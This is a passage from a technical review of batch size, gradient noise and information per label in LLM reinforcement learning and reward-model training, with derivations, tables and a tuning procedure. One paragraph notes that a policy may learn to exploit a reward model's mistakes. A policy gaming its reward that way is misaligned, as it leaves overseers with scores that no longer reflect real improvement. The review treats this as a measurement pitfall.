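In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the square-root rule alone is enough for language models. The researchers, from Tencent's Hunyuan team, used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 4,853 mathematics problems, with 8 answers per problem. They updated the policy once per batch of answers. They favoured problems that the policy solved about half the time and discarded groups in which all answers succeeded or all failed, so their counts include only answers used in an update.

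Runs with 512 to 8,192 answers per update had accuracies on competition problems within about one percentage point of each other after the same total number of answers. Accuracy differed more in the runs with 16,384 and 32,768 answers per update. The table shows what each run needed to reach about 77% accuracy.

| Answers per update | Learning rate (millionths) | Updates | Answers used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
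| 512 | 0.71 | 200 | 102,000 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 120 | 123,000 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 1.41 | 60 | 123,000 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 2 | 30 | 123,000 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 2.83 | 15 | 123,000 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 4 | 12 | 197,000 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 5.66 | 6 | 197,000 | 14.0 |
| 2,048, learning rate not scaled | 1 | 100 | 205,000 | 16.9 |

The last row shows how much the learning rate matters. Doubling the batch from 1,024 without raising the learning rate took 67% more answers, and so more time than not doubling it. The team tested accuracy only at intervals, so the true increase could be nearer 50%.

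Larger batches also saved time on the same hardware. The model reached the target in 29% less time with 8,192 answers per update than with 1,024. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the processors have to read its parameters from memory. When the model writes many answers at once, one read serves all of them. The time taken by the update itself still grows in proportion to the batch. In general, a larger batch saves time only if it speeds up the production of answers by more than it increases the number needed to reach the target.

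The gradients were mostly noise throughout this range. The length of a purely noisy gradient would fall in proportion to the batch size to the power −0.5, and the Hunyuan team measured an exponent of −0.468 between 512 and 8,192 answers. From 16,384 to 32,768 answers, the length fell by 18%, compared with 29% for pure noise. The formula for two batch sizes gives a noise scale of about 39,000 answers from the first result and about 30,000 from the second.

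These estimates are rough, because the gradients came from separate runs and the largest batch allowed only three or four updates in the period measured. But they fit the results quite well. With a critical batch size of 30,000, the standard trade-off curve predicts that batches of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 need 23%, 50% and 102% more answers than a batch of 1,024. The measured increases were 0%, 60% and 60%, though the tests were too far apart to reliably detect a 23% increase.

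The results for PPO were less consistent. The Hunyuan team trained a different model on mathematics, science and logic, and its curves matched from 256 to 2,048 answers but not at 4,096. Estimating the noise scale from the gradients in the same two ways gives about 14,000 and 1,200, which are too far apart to be useful.

### Eight steps per batch of answers

Many developers split each batch of answers into smaller batches and take a training step on each, because producing answers takes most of the compute. In *Two Clocks*, Li, Quan and colleagues (2026) studied this setting by training a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, again with 8 answers per problem and the square-root rule. The policy wrote between 512 and 8,192 answers at a time, called the rollout batch, and the researchers took eight training steps on them before generating new ones. The smallest setting, 512 answers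 in eight batches of 64, has the same batch sizes as InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage.

At saved points in training, they compared the squared length of the gradient averaged over a whole rollout batch with the squared length expected from noise alone. The two values agreed to within 4%, which was too close to distinguish the signal from zero. The measurement therefore gives only a lower limit on the noise scale, which was above 60,000 answers at every point after the first few steps. With a noise scale that large, the expected cosine between the estimated gradient and the true gradient is at most 0.03 for 64 answers and at most 0.09 for 512.

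At the lowest learning rate, the policy needed 40% more answers to reach 15% accuracy with rollout batches of 4,096 answers than with batches of 512. It needed 72% more at five times that learning rate and 134% more at ten times. According to the original theory, rollout batches of a few thousand answers should have wasted almost nothing. Fitting the usual trade-off curve gives critical rollout batches of about 9,300, 4,000 and 1,900 answers for the three learning rates, in the same order. Each rollout batch covered eight steps, so these are only about 1,200, 500 and 240 answers per step.

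The effect also appeared with another set of problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model and with a general-purpose model, though the size of the effect varied greatly. The general-purpose model needed about 86,000 answers to reach 8% accuracy with the large batch and 14,000 with the small one.

### Why the learning rate changes the critical batch

The original theory chooses the best learning rate for each batch size. The square-root rule assigns one instead. *Two Clocks* derives the consequences from the same quadratic approximation of the loss. Let $b$ be the number of answers per step, $\sigma^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ the variance of a single answer's gradient, and $\eta = \kappa\sqrt{b}$ the learning rate, where $\kappa$ stays fixed as the batch grows. Far below the noise scale, a batch gradient has a typical length of $\sigma/\sqrt{b}$. In a simplified version of Adam that divides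 the whole gradient by this length, the step is

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\frac{\eta\sqrt{b}}{\sigma}\,G_{\text{est}} = -\frac{\kappa b}{\sigma}\,G_{\text{est}}.$$

Substituting this into the quadratic approximation, averaging over the noise and dividing by $b$ gives the expected progress per answer:

$$\frac{\kappa |G|^2}{\sigma} - \frac{\kappa^2}{2\sigma^2}\left(\operatorname{tr}(H\Sigma) + b\,G^T H G\right).$$

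Only the last term depends on the batch size. A larger batch covers the same distance in fewer, longer steps, and the slope changes more during a longer step before the next gradient corrects the direction. The last term grows with $\kappa^2$ while the main gain grows only with $\kappa$, so at a higher learning rate, batches become wasteful at a smaller size.

The result is easier to interpret if $f$ is the learning rate relative to the one that makes the fastest progress with tiny batches. The critical batch size per step is then

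$$b^* = \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}\left(\frac{2}{f} - 1\right).$$

For a noise scale of 60,000 answers, this gives the following values.

| Learning rate relative to the best for tiny batches | Critical batch size per step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60,000 |
| 1.5 | 20,000 |
| 1.9 | 3,200 |
| 1.98 | 600 |
| 2 | 0 |

The critical batch equals the noise scale when the learning rate is ideal for tiny batches, and it shrinks to nothing when the learning rate is twice as high. At that point even tiny batches make no progress on average. (With a rate below the ideal one, the formula gives values above the noise scale, where its assumptions no longer hold.)

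The derivation explains why the critical batch fell as the learning rate rose, but not by how much. A tenfold increase in $\kappa$ should reduce the critical batch at least tenfold, but the measured reduction was about fivefold. If the noise scale weighted by curvature is also above 60,000, all three learning rates would have to lie within about 2% of the point where progress stops, which is impossible if the other quantities are fixed. But those quantities can change as the policy trains. McCandlish and colleagues observed that even well-tuned runs drift towards steps about twice as long as the best one, which corresponds to $f = 2$. The noise may also lie mostly in directions with little curvature, which would make the curvature-weighted noise scale much smaller than the simple one. Li, Quan and colleagues didn't measure the curvature, so their experiments can't distinguish these explanations.

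### Collapse after a similar number of answers

The other "clock" in the title concerns how long training lasts before it breaks down. Li, Quan and colleagues removed clipping, PPO's limit on changes in token probabilities, and trained until accuracy fell below half its best value or the gradients became abnormally large. At the highest learning rate, training lasted about 650 steps with rollout batches of 512 answers and only 56 to 80 steps with batches of 4,096. In both cases, that was 30,000 to 50,000 answers.

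Their explanation is that a policy collapses after moving a certain distance in a consistent direction. One step moves it by $\kappa b|G|/\sigma$ on average, so each answer contributes $\kappa|G|/\sigma$ whatever the batch size. The predicted number of answers before collapse is

$$N_{\text{fail}} = C\,\frac{\sqrt{b}}{\eta},$$

where $C$ is a constant for the model and task. Halving the learning rate should double this number. If random noise caused the collapse instead, halving the learning rate should quadruple it, because random movements partly cancel.

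A fit to 21 runs gave an increase of about 1.6 times, which is closer to steady movement than to noise. Of the 18 runs that collapsed, 14 did so within a factor of 1.5 of the prediction. Individual runs are still hard to predict. Accuracy collapsed after about 86,000 answers in one run and 26,000 in another that differed only in the random seed.

Clipping roughly doubled the time to collapse for the small batch and quadrupled it for the large one. At the higher learning rates, clipping affected about 0.5% of the large batch's tokens, but the gradient from those tokens was more than half as long as the full gradient. Loosening the clipping limit made learning faster at first, but accuracy later declined, and one of two runs collapsed.

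These results suggest starting with small batches, which use answers more efficiently, and switching to large ones before the small-batch run becomes unstable. Li, Quan and colleagues trained on about 98,000 answers, using rollout batches of 512 for the first 24,600 and 4,096 or 8,192 for the rest. Accuracy stayed close to that of the best fixed batch size, although three quarters of the answers came from large batches. Switching at 25,000, 49,000 or 74,000 answers worked about equally well, but switching at 12,000 lost some of the early advantage. The best fixed rollout batch size was 1,536, so a developer who doesn't need very large batches for speed could use that throughout. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) also proposes increasing the batch size during training, for reinforcement learning in general, and sets it according to how stable the policy's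 behaviour has become.

### Why the two studies differ

The gap in *Two Clocks* was smaller with one step per rollout batch. Rollout batches of 4,096 needed 23% to 43% more answers than batches of 512, a difference the tests in the Hunyuan study could easily have missed. The studies also used very different learning rates relative to their batch sizes. In the table, $\kappa$ is the learning rate divided by the square root of the number of answers per step. The critical batches for one-step runs come from applying the paper's formula to its reported results.

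| Study | Steps per rollout batch | $\kappa$ (hundred-millionths) | Critical rollout batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan | 1 | 3.1 | Curves separate between 8,192 and 16,384 |
| *Two Clocks* | 1 | 4.4 | 7,900 |
| *Two Clocks* | 8 | 12.5 | 9,300 |
| *Two Clocks* | 1 | 22 | 11,000 |
| *Two Clocks* | 8 | 62.5 | 4,000 |
| *Two Clocks* | 8 | 125 | 1,900 |

The four cautious settings agree surprisingly well, at around 10,000 answers. The critical batch falls only when $\kappa$ is high. Taking eight steps instead of one at the same learning rate raises $\kappa$ by a factor of $\sqrt{8}$, or about 2.8, because each step then uses an eighth of the answers. Multi-step training is therefore more aggressive than it looks from the learning rate alone. (The comparison between studies is loose, since the same learning rate can have different effects in different models.)

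Curvature within single steps can't be the whole explanation. At 9,300 answers per rollout batch, the eight-step run used only about 1,200 answers per step, while the one-step run with a somewhat higher $\kappa$ could use 11,000. One possible reason is that the policy generates no new answers between the eight steps. The later steps use answers from an older version of the policy, so the eight steps may behave partly like one long one. The derivation in *Two Clocks* leaves this out by treating every small batch as fresh.

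### Large batches in long runs

A batch that learns slowly at first may still be the better choice for a long run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a combination of methods that they call ScaleRL. They summarised each run by fitting a curve to its pass rate $R$ on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours:

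$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the pass rate that the run would eventually approach, and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the improvement. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

| Batch size | Eventual pass rate | GPU-hours to half the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 60.5% | 2,818 |
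| 768 | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| 2,048 | 64.5% | 10,909 |

Three repeated runs suggested an error margin of about 2 percentage points for the eventual pass rate, so the advantage of the largest batch is probably real, but the difference between the two smaller ones could easily be chance. The paper gives the largest batch as 2,048 prompts in one place, but also describes it as about 2.5 times the usual size, which fits 2,048 answers rather than prompts.

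The batch of 2,048 reaches a higher final result than the batch of 768, but the fitted curves imply that it pulls ahead only after 30,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours if the starting pass rate is between 20% and 40%. However, on a separate competition test, the larger batch was ahead at every stage. Smaller batches also stopped improving early on such tests while their pass rate on held-out problems like the training ones was still rising, so that pass rate may understate the benefit of large batches.

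The slow start may come partly from the learning rate. Khatri and colleagues list a constant rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ in their training setup. If they kept it for the largest batch, the Hunyuan result suggests that the policy learned more slowly than necessary. The constant rate could also explain part of the higher ceiling. As in pretraining, noisy small batches keep the parameters fluctuating, and a larger batch reduces the fluctuations. Lowering the learning rate late in training might therefore give a small batch some of the same benefit.

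Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied how to divide a fixed total number of sampled answers between problems per batch, answers per problem and update steps in *IsoCompute Playbook*. They used pass-or-fail rewards and three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. At 8,192 answers per batch, the square-root rule again worked better than keeping the learning rate constant or scaling it in proportion to batch size.

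The best number of answers per problem rose with the total budget and then levelled off. It reached 512 on problems that the model initially solved 30% to 60% of the time. On hard problems, which the model solved at most about 6% of the time, it levelled off earlier, because extra answers to a problem that the model can't solve give no signal. The number of problems per batch mattered less. Varying it changed performance by 1.9% on the easier problems and 2.2% on the hard ones, while varying the number of answers per problem changed performance by 9.2% and 3.1%.

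This seems to conflict with the other studies, but they compared narrower ranges of group size than the 8 to 2,048 answers in *IsoCompute Playbook*. The Hunyuan team compared groups of 8 and 16 and found that only the total number of answers mattered, and Khatri and colleagues found little difference between groups of 8, 16, 24 and 32. Cheng and colleagues also trained on the same problems for many passes. They found that training on one problem could make the policy worse at another, and that larger groups spread the improvement more evenly across problems. When they cut the training set from 6,000 problems to 500, the best group size fell from 512 to 256, because the policy overfitted before it could benefit from more answers.

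### A procedure for choosing a batch

The useful batch size depends on the learning rate and the number of steps per rollout batch, so no published noise scale can replace a few test runs. The following procedure combines the methods above.

1. Decide how many optimizer steps to take on each rollout batch, and keep that number fixed during the comparison.
2. Start with a rollout batch of about 500 to 1,000 answers and tune the learning rate there. Include a warm-up period, and watch for collapse. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), training with batches of 64 collapsed immediately at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate rose gradually at first and then declined.
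3. Quadruple the batch, double the learning rate, and compare accuracy after the same number of answers, not the same number of steps. Test accuracy often enough to notice a difference of 10% or 20% in the answers needed.
4. Repeat until the larger batch clearly falls behind. The largest batch that kept up is a good default.
5. Measure how quickly the hardware produces and processes answers. A batch that needs 60% more answers saves time only if it handles more than 1.6 times as many per hour.
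6. For a long run, try enlarging the batch partway through, before the small-batch run becomes unstable.

Measuring the gradient's length is a way to check for noise that takes little compute. If doubling the batch shortens the gradient by almost 30%, it is still mostly noise. That alone doesn't justify a larger batch, because the gradients in *Two Clocks* were almost entirely noise even at batch sizes that were already wasteful.

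Comparing accuracy in this way is harder with human preferences, because there is no automatic check of whether the policy has really improved. A reward model's score can't serve as that check, since the batch size that raises the score fastest may just be the one at which the policy learns fastest to exploit the reward model's mistakes. A developer would need people to compare answers from the different runs, at least at a few matching points.

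The best batch size might be larger or smaller with a reward model. Its graded scores waste fewer groups, but their random errors add noise. The long runs in which large batches did best depended on a reward that stayed correct as the policy improved. A reward model is much less certain to stay correct.

Li, Quan and colleagues trained without the drift penalty usual in preference training, so their prediction of when training collapses may not apply there. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that smaller reward models gave noisier scores, and that training with them needed such a penalty and adjustments to the rewards to stay stable. Training with the largest reward model, which had 72 billion parameters, needed neither.

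Preference runs may also be too short for very large batches. InstructGPT's 256,000 rollouts were enough for 500 rollout batches of 512, but would have filled only 31 batches of 8,192. If people, rather than a reward model, judged every rollout, wasted rollouts would waste human work as well as computation. In the Hunyuan runs, people would have had to judge about 74,000 more rollouts to reach the same accuracy with 16,384 rollouts per update than with 8,192.

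## Putting the two signals on one scale

Pretraining studies usually count tokens, reward-model developers count comparisons, and reinforcement-learning researchers count rollouts. Their figures can go in one table after conversion to a common unit, but some come from gradients and others only from how well training went.

### Noise scales and useful batches

The table marks each figure as measured (computed from gradients), bounded (the gradients give only a limit) or inferred (from training results at different batch sizes). For reward models, the conversion to tokens assumes two answers of 500 tokens per comparison. For policies, it multiplies the number of answers by the longest permitted length, so the true token counts are lower.

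| Training | Quantity | Tokens | Sequences | Human judgements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, Aach and colleagues | Noise scale, end of training | 0.5–1 million | About 500–1,000 | None | Measured |
| Pretraining, Kaplan and colleagues | Critical batch, largest models | 1–2 million | About 1,000–2,000 | None | Inferred |
| Pretraining, Merrill and colleagues | Critical batch at the plateau | 17 million | About 4,100 | None | Inferred, upper estimate |
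| Reward model | Noise scale | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | No measurement |
| Reward model, WorldPM | Critical batch | Several million or more | Twice the comparisons | Several thousand or more (forum votes) | Inferred |
| Reward model, *Skywork-Reward-V2* | Batch used without visible harm | About 10 million | 20,480 | 10,240 (some by AI) | Inferred |
| Policy, Li and colleagues (Hunyuan) | Noise scale | Up to 640 million | About 30,000–39,000 | None | Measured, roughly |
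| Policy, same runs | Largest batch that kept up | Up to 130 million | 8,192 | None | Inferred |
| Policy, *Two Clocks* | Noise scale | Not given | Over 60,000 | None | Bounded |
| Policy, Wei and colleagues, mathematics | Batch at which scores stopped rising | Up to 4 million | About 1,000 | None | Inferred |

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used batches of 256 comparisons while developing its reward models and 10,240 for the final runs. It reports that the larger batches gave faster convergence with a "negligible impact on performance". If the critical batch size were 1,000, the larger batches would need about nine times as many comparisons to get the same result, which would be hard to miss. The critical batch size is therefore probably closer to 10,000, unless the dataset was so large that much of it was redundant. The learning rate also changed, so these runs don't isolate the effect of batch size.

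Counted in sequences, the policy noise scales are 30 to more than 100 times those of pretraining, but the useful batch sizes differ much less. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, batches of 1,000 answers were about enough, although the learning rate was the same at every batch size, which limits how much a large batch can help. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the noise scale and the best batch size for agents that learned to predict the value of actions in simulated control tasks. The table is therefore better evidence that policy gradients are noisy than that they need batches a hundred times larger.

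Human judgements appear only in the rows for reward models, where nobody has measured the noise scale. If people scored every rollout, each sequence used to train a policy would need one human judgement, so a single update with a batch as large as the noise scale would take at least 30,000 judgements.

### A fair test at one checkpoint

These figures come from different models, datasets and stages of training. The stage matters because the noise scale rises as the average gradient shrinks. Reinforcement learning starts from a model that already answers fairly well, so its average gradient may be small for that reason alone. If the variance is the same, an average gradient one fifth as long makes the noise scale 25 times as large, which would account for most of a thirtyfold gap.

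Comparing the lengths of the gradients directly doesn't help, because they depend on constant factors that don't affect the noise scale. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026), DPO gradients typically had lengths of 10 to 100, while GRPO gradients stayed below 0.1. DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer and GRPO averages over them, so for answers of 5,000 tokens this difference alone can change the length by a factor of 5,000.

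A fair test would use one saved model and one set of prompts. Each prompt would have a reference answer, a human comparison and a group of rollouts scored by a reward model. Researchers could then compute the next-token, DPO and policy gradients at two batch sizes, counted in prompts, without updating the model. DPO suits this test better than reward-model training because it changes the same parameters as the other two objectives. Apparently no one has published such a measurement.

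One obstacle is the number of answers the model must generate. *GradAlign* (2026) estimated how closely the policy gradients of training problems matched the gradient on a validation set, then repeated the estimates with fresh answers. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.30 using 32 answers per problem, 0.49 using 128 and 0.79 using 512. The model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a program checked the answers.

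The closest comparison is by Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with GRPO and automatic rewards. In each layer, they divided the squared length of the average gradient by the gradient's variance. At a given batch size, this ratio is inversely proportional to the noise scale. The ratio was much lower for GRPO throughout training. The two runs appear to have been separate, so their parameters would have differed after the first step.

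Fan and colleagues also derive an approximate formula for the gap:

$$\frac{\mathcal{B}_{\text{GRPO}}}{\mathcal{B}_{\text{supervised}}} \approx \frac{|\bar{s}|^2}{p(1-p)\,|\Delta|^2}.$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average gradient per token of the reference answers, $p$ is the policy's success rate, and $\Delta$ is the difference between the average token gradients of successful and failed answers. If $\bar{s}$ and $\Delta$ have the same length, GRPO is four times as noisy even at a success rate of 50%, and about 100 times as noisy at 1%.

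The length of the answer affects the comparison through $\Delta$, even though it seems to cancel. If one token in 500 separates success from failure, the average difference per token is only 1/500 of the difference at that token. The supervised signal isn't diluted this way if every token in a reference answer pushes in the same average direction. That assumption favors supervised training, so the formula probably exaggerates the gap for long answers. Still, *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that only a small fraction of token positions carry the useful signal in models trained with GRPO, PPO and a third method, which suggests that the dilution is real.

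Fan and colleagues' training results also fit the measurement. The optimizer Muon gives all the main directions of an update roughly equal weight, so it amplifies weak directions, which are often mostly noise. It works well in pretraining, but it reduced accuracy to near zero in all eight combinations of two reinforcement learning methods, two model sizes and two datasets. A modified version that suppresses weak directions learned faster than Adam with weight decay in all eight. When they reversed the filter to favour weak directions, the model stopped improving. Together, the two filter results make noise a convincing explanation for the collapse, which alone could have had other causes.

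### How many bits a judgement carries

A comparison carries a full bit only if raters are perfectly reliable and either answer was equally likely to be better beforehand. If raters are right with probability $q$, the information is

$$1 - H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q).$$

$H(q)$ is the entropy of the raters' mistakes, the part of the bit that they use up.

| Rater reliability | Bits per comparison | Comparisons per bit |
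|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 84% (InstructGPT's training labellers) | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 34 |
| 55% | 0.007 | 138 |

These values depend on how raters make mistakes as well as how often they agree. Raters who know the answer on 45% of pairs and guess at random on the rest agree as often as InstructGPT's labellers did. Their labels carry an average of 0.15 bits each if the developer can't tell which ones are guesses, and 0.45 bits if the developer can. Having raters mark the pairs where they felt they were guessing could therefore triple the information.

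A label also provides less information when the reward model can already predict it. If the model assigns a well-calibrated 95% probability to one answer being better, an 84% reliable label adds about 0.07 bits.

Rankings contain less information than their number of comparisons suggests. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons but at most 18.5 bits, because it picks one of 362,880 possible orders. For InstructGPT's 33,000 prompts, the limit is between about 150,000 and 610,000 bits, depending on how many answers labellers ranked for each. At 3 bits per token, that equals the information in 50,000 to 200,000 tokens of ordinary text, roughly one novel. Label noise reduces the information further.

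Thinking Machines proves a similar limit for rollouts. In a policy-gradient update, the gradient of the log-probability depends only on the policy and the sampled answer, so all the information about the reward comes from the score. For pass-or-fail rewards, that is about one bit per rollout, however many parameters the model has. The limit applies to policy gradients but not to every kind of reinforcement learning. A method that also learned to predict its environment's responses could get more information from each rollout.

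In the experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 answers to each, the limit is 320,000 bits, so Thinking Machines expected that changing very few parameters would be enough. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The smallest version added about 3 million parameters to a model with 8 billion and did as well as training the full model. In supervised runs, small LoRA versions fell behind as the amount of data grew. These results fit the bit count but don't confirm it, because a small change might also be enough if the model already knew most of the mathematics.

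The reward model also limits what a policy can learn about human preferences. InstructGPT's 256,000 scored rollouts couldn't give the policy more information about the labellers' preferences than the reward model had learned from their rankings.

### Why bits and gradient noise differ

With a single feature and unreliable raters, the two measures nearly agree. At 55% reliability, it takes 138 comparisons to get one bit, and the noise scale is 99. In other cases they can differ greatly, as some of the earlier invented examples show.

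| Example | Bits per example | Noise scale |
|---|---|---|
| One-token answer, right half the time, good baseline | 1 | 0 |
| 500-token answer, only the first token matters | 1 | 499 |
| Comparison, 84% reliable, 1 varying feature | 0.36 | 2.4 |
| Comparison, 84% reliable, 10,000 features | 0.36 | 34,000 |
| "Tea" or "coffee" equally likely, model gives one 60% | 1.03 | 25 |
| "Tea" or "coffee" equally likely, model gives one 51% | 1.0003 | 2,500 |

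The number of bits in the data limits what any learner could conclude from it, while the noise scale describes how many examples one particular kind of update has to average. A perfect critic would remove nearly all the noise in the second row without adding any information about the reward. More labels add information but don't change the noise in each example's gradient.

The last two rows show why bits per token can be misleading in pretraining. In both cases the next word carries about one bit of surprise, but most of that comes from a choice nobody could predict. Only 0.03 bits can improve the model in the first case and 0.0003 in the second, and the rest adds noise to the gradient.

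### Whether a few bits are enough

Commentators disagree about how much the low bit count matters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats it as a serious inefficiency. It checks its estimate of 3 bits per token of text by assuming that GPT-4 has about a trillion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. Storing that many parameters takes about 3 bits per training token, so the model has room for the estimated amount of information. But Thinking Machines cites research in which networks retained only about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could retain only about 0.2 bits per token, which would make text's advantage over preference data one-fifteenth as large.

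The case against reinforcement learning is strongest when the policy rarely succeeds. If a policy gives the right answer with probability $p$, telling it that answer provides $-\log_2 p$ bits of information, while telling it only whether its own attempt was right provides $H(p)$ bits on average, where $H$ is the binary entropy.

| Success rate | Bits from seeing the right answer | Bits from a verdict |
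|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

A verdict on an attempt gives more information than the right answer once the success rate passes 50%. But if each tenfold rise in the success rate takes a similar amount of computation, a policy that at first succeeds once in 100,000 attempts spends most of its training learning almost nothing from each attempt.

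The arithmetic is correct, and gradient noise makes the problem worse at low success rates. As $p$ approaches zero, the provisional limit derived by Zhang and colleagues shrinks in the same way. But the starting rate is a weak assumption, because developers don't normally begin reinforcement learning with a policy that succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. They use a pretrained and usually fine-tuned model, and they can choose prompts that it sometimes solves.

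Human comparisons largely avoid the problem. When a weak policy writes two bad answers, a rater can still say which is less bad, and each answer is equally likely to win. The label therefore carries its full 0.36 bits, whereas a pass-or-fail verdict would carry almost none. This works only if raters can tell bad answers apart, and when both are hopelessly wrong proofs, the choice may be random.

Defenders of reinforcement learning reply that its few bits concern the goal, unlike most of the bits in text. Morris and colleagues make this case for fine-tuning. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn the wording along with the method. Rewards separate the two because, over many sampled answers, features that go with high rewards add up and unrelated ones cancel.

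Suppose a policy writes many answers, discards the failures and trains on the successes by ordinary next-token prediction. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) points out that with pass-or-fail rewards, this method and a policy gradient push in the same direction on average. Multiplying an answer's gradient by 1 or 0 is the same as keeping or discarding the answer. The policy wrote the text itself, so the only new information is which answers passed. Counting bits per token would wrongly suggest that this method provides hundreds of times more information than a policy gradient, because every token is a target.

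The two methods still differ in noise. Training on successes also reinforces habits that are just as common in failures, while GRPO cancels this effect by comparing answers to the same prompt. In the 500-token example, training on successes alone is equivalent to using no baseline. This makes almost no difference at a 1% success rate, but at 99% it makes the noise scale about 100 times as large. If reinforcement learning beats training on successes, the reason may be lower variance rather than better information.

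Text written by someone else contains new information, and its value depends on how much of that information is relevant to the goal. The cosine formula for biased gradients lets us compare the two signals. The table uses invented noise scales of 1,000 sequences for next-token prediction and 30,000 sequences for the policy gradient. In this example, the policy's reward is exactly right, while the average next-token gradient is only partly aligned with the goal.

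| Update | Cosine with the goal, batch of 100 | Batch of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Next-token prediction, alignment 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| Next-token prediction, alignment 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

With well-chosen text, next-token prediction is better until the batch reaches about 9,000. But if the text has little to do with the goal, the policy gradient is better at every batch size, even though it is 30 times as noisy. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about different data. Apparently no one has measured this alignment for a real model. With human preferences, the policy gradient would also be imperfectly aligned, because the reward model makes mistakes.

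*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which both kinds of training were needed. The researchers first fine-tuned a model on a mixture of demonstrations, and its accuracy levelled off below their baseline. GRPO then raised it to the baseline with few samples, even when it started from the model saved after the first pass through the data. The researchers suggest that the early gains came from the demonstrations and that reinforcement learning only drew them out. If so, the few bits from reinforcement learning were enough because supervised training had already supplied most of what the task required.

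### How pretraining makes rewards go further

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence directly. They chose chess because a program can check every move and small models can learn to play. Their models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters and first learned to predict moves in human games. Supervised fine-tuning then taught them to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. Finally, the researchers used GRPO to train them on puzzles, with a reward of 1 if every move was correct and 0 otherwise.

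From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they fitted a formula for the share of puzzles that a model solves on its first attempt:

$$R = f(L) + g(N, T)\,\log_{10}\frac{C_{\text{RL}}}{C_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N$ the number of parameters, $T$ the number of pretraining tokens, and $C_{\text{RL}}$ the computation spent on reinforcement learning. The first term is the score at a reference amount of computation, $C_{\text{ref}}$, and it is higher for models with lower pretraining loss. The rank correlation between this score and the loss had an absolute value of 0.93 to 0.99, depending on the reference chosen. The second term contains the slope $g$, the improvement from each tenfold increase in $C_{\text{RL}}$. This slope grew roughly in proportion to the logarithm of $T$, with a correlation of 0.84.

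More pretraining therefore gives the policy a better start and makes it learn faster from rewards. Suppose, using hypothetical numbers, that tenfold more reinforcement learning adds 5 percentage points after short pretraining and 8 after long pretraining. A gain of 10 points would then take 100 times the reinforcement learning computation after short pretraining, but about 18 times after long pretraining.

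A likely reason is that longer pretraining raises the initial success rate. More groups then contain both successes and failures, each verdict carries more information, and the noise scale falls. Shen and colleagues didn't measure gradients, so this explanation is untested. The slope also applies only over a limited range, because it shrinks as a model gets close to solving all the puzzles.

The best split of computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning depended on the total budget. A model with 20 million parameters did best with about 5% of the computation used for reinforcement learning at small budgets and 32% at large ones. Extra rewards couldn't make up for too little pretraining, but once the model was good enough, they helped more than further pretraining did.

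In the experiments, reinforcement learning on easy puzzles mostly strengthened correct moves that the pretrained model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. So a low starting probability doesn't rule out learning, although 5% is far above the 1 in 100,000 where the bit count makes learning look hopeless.

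Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics across 14 checkpoints of one language model with 1 billion parameters, saved after 10 to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. All their rewards were automatic. With human preferences, a stronger pretrained model could also help the reward model learn from comparisons. This happened in WorldPM's objective tests but not in its subjective ones.

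## How much more comparisons improve the result

Each extra comparison takes human work, and the benefit of adding more shrinks quickly. In the studies that measured this, doubling the number of comparisons made a reward model about one percentage point more accurate. The improvement in the policy's answers may grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

### About one point per doubling

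*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained seven reward models, with 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, fitted a formula to reward models that learned which of two replies crowdworkers found more helpful:

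$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007\,\log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015\,\log\frac{D}{80{,}000}.$$

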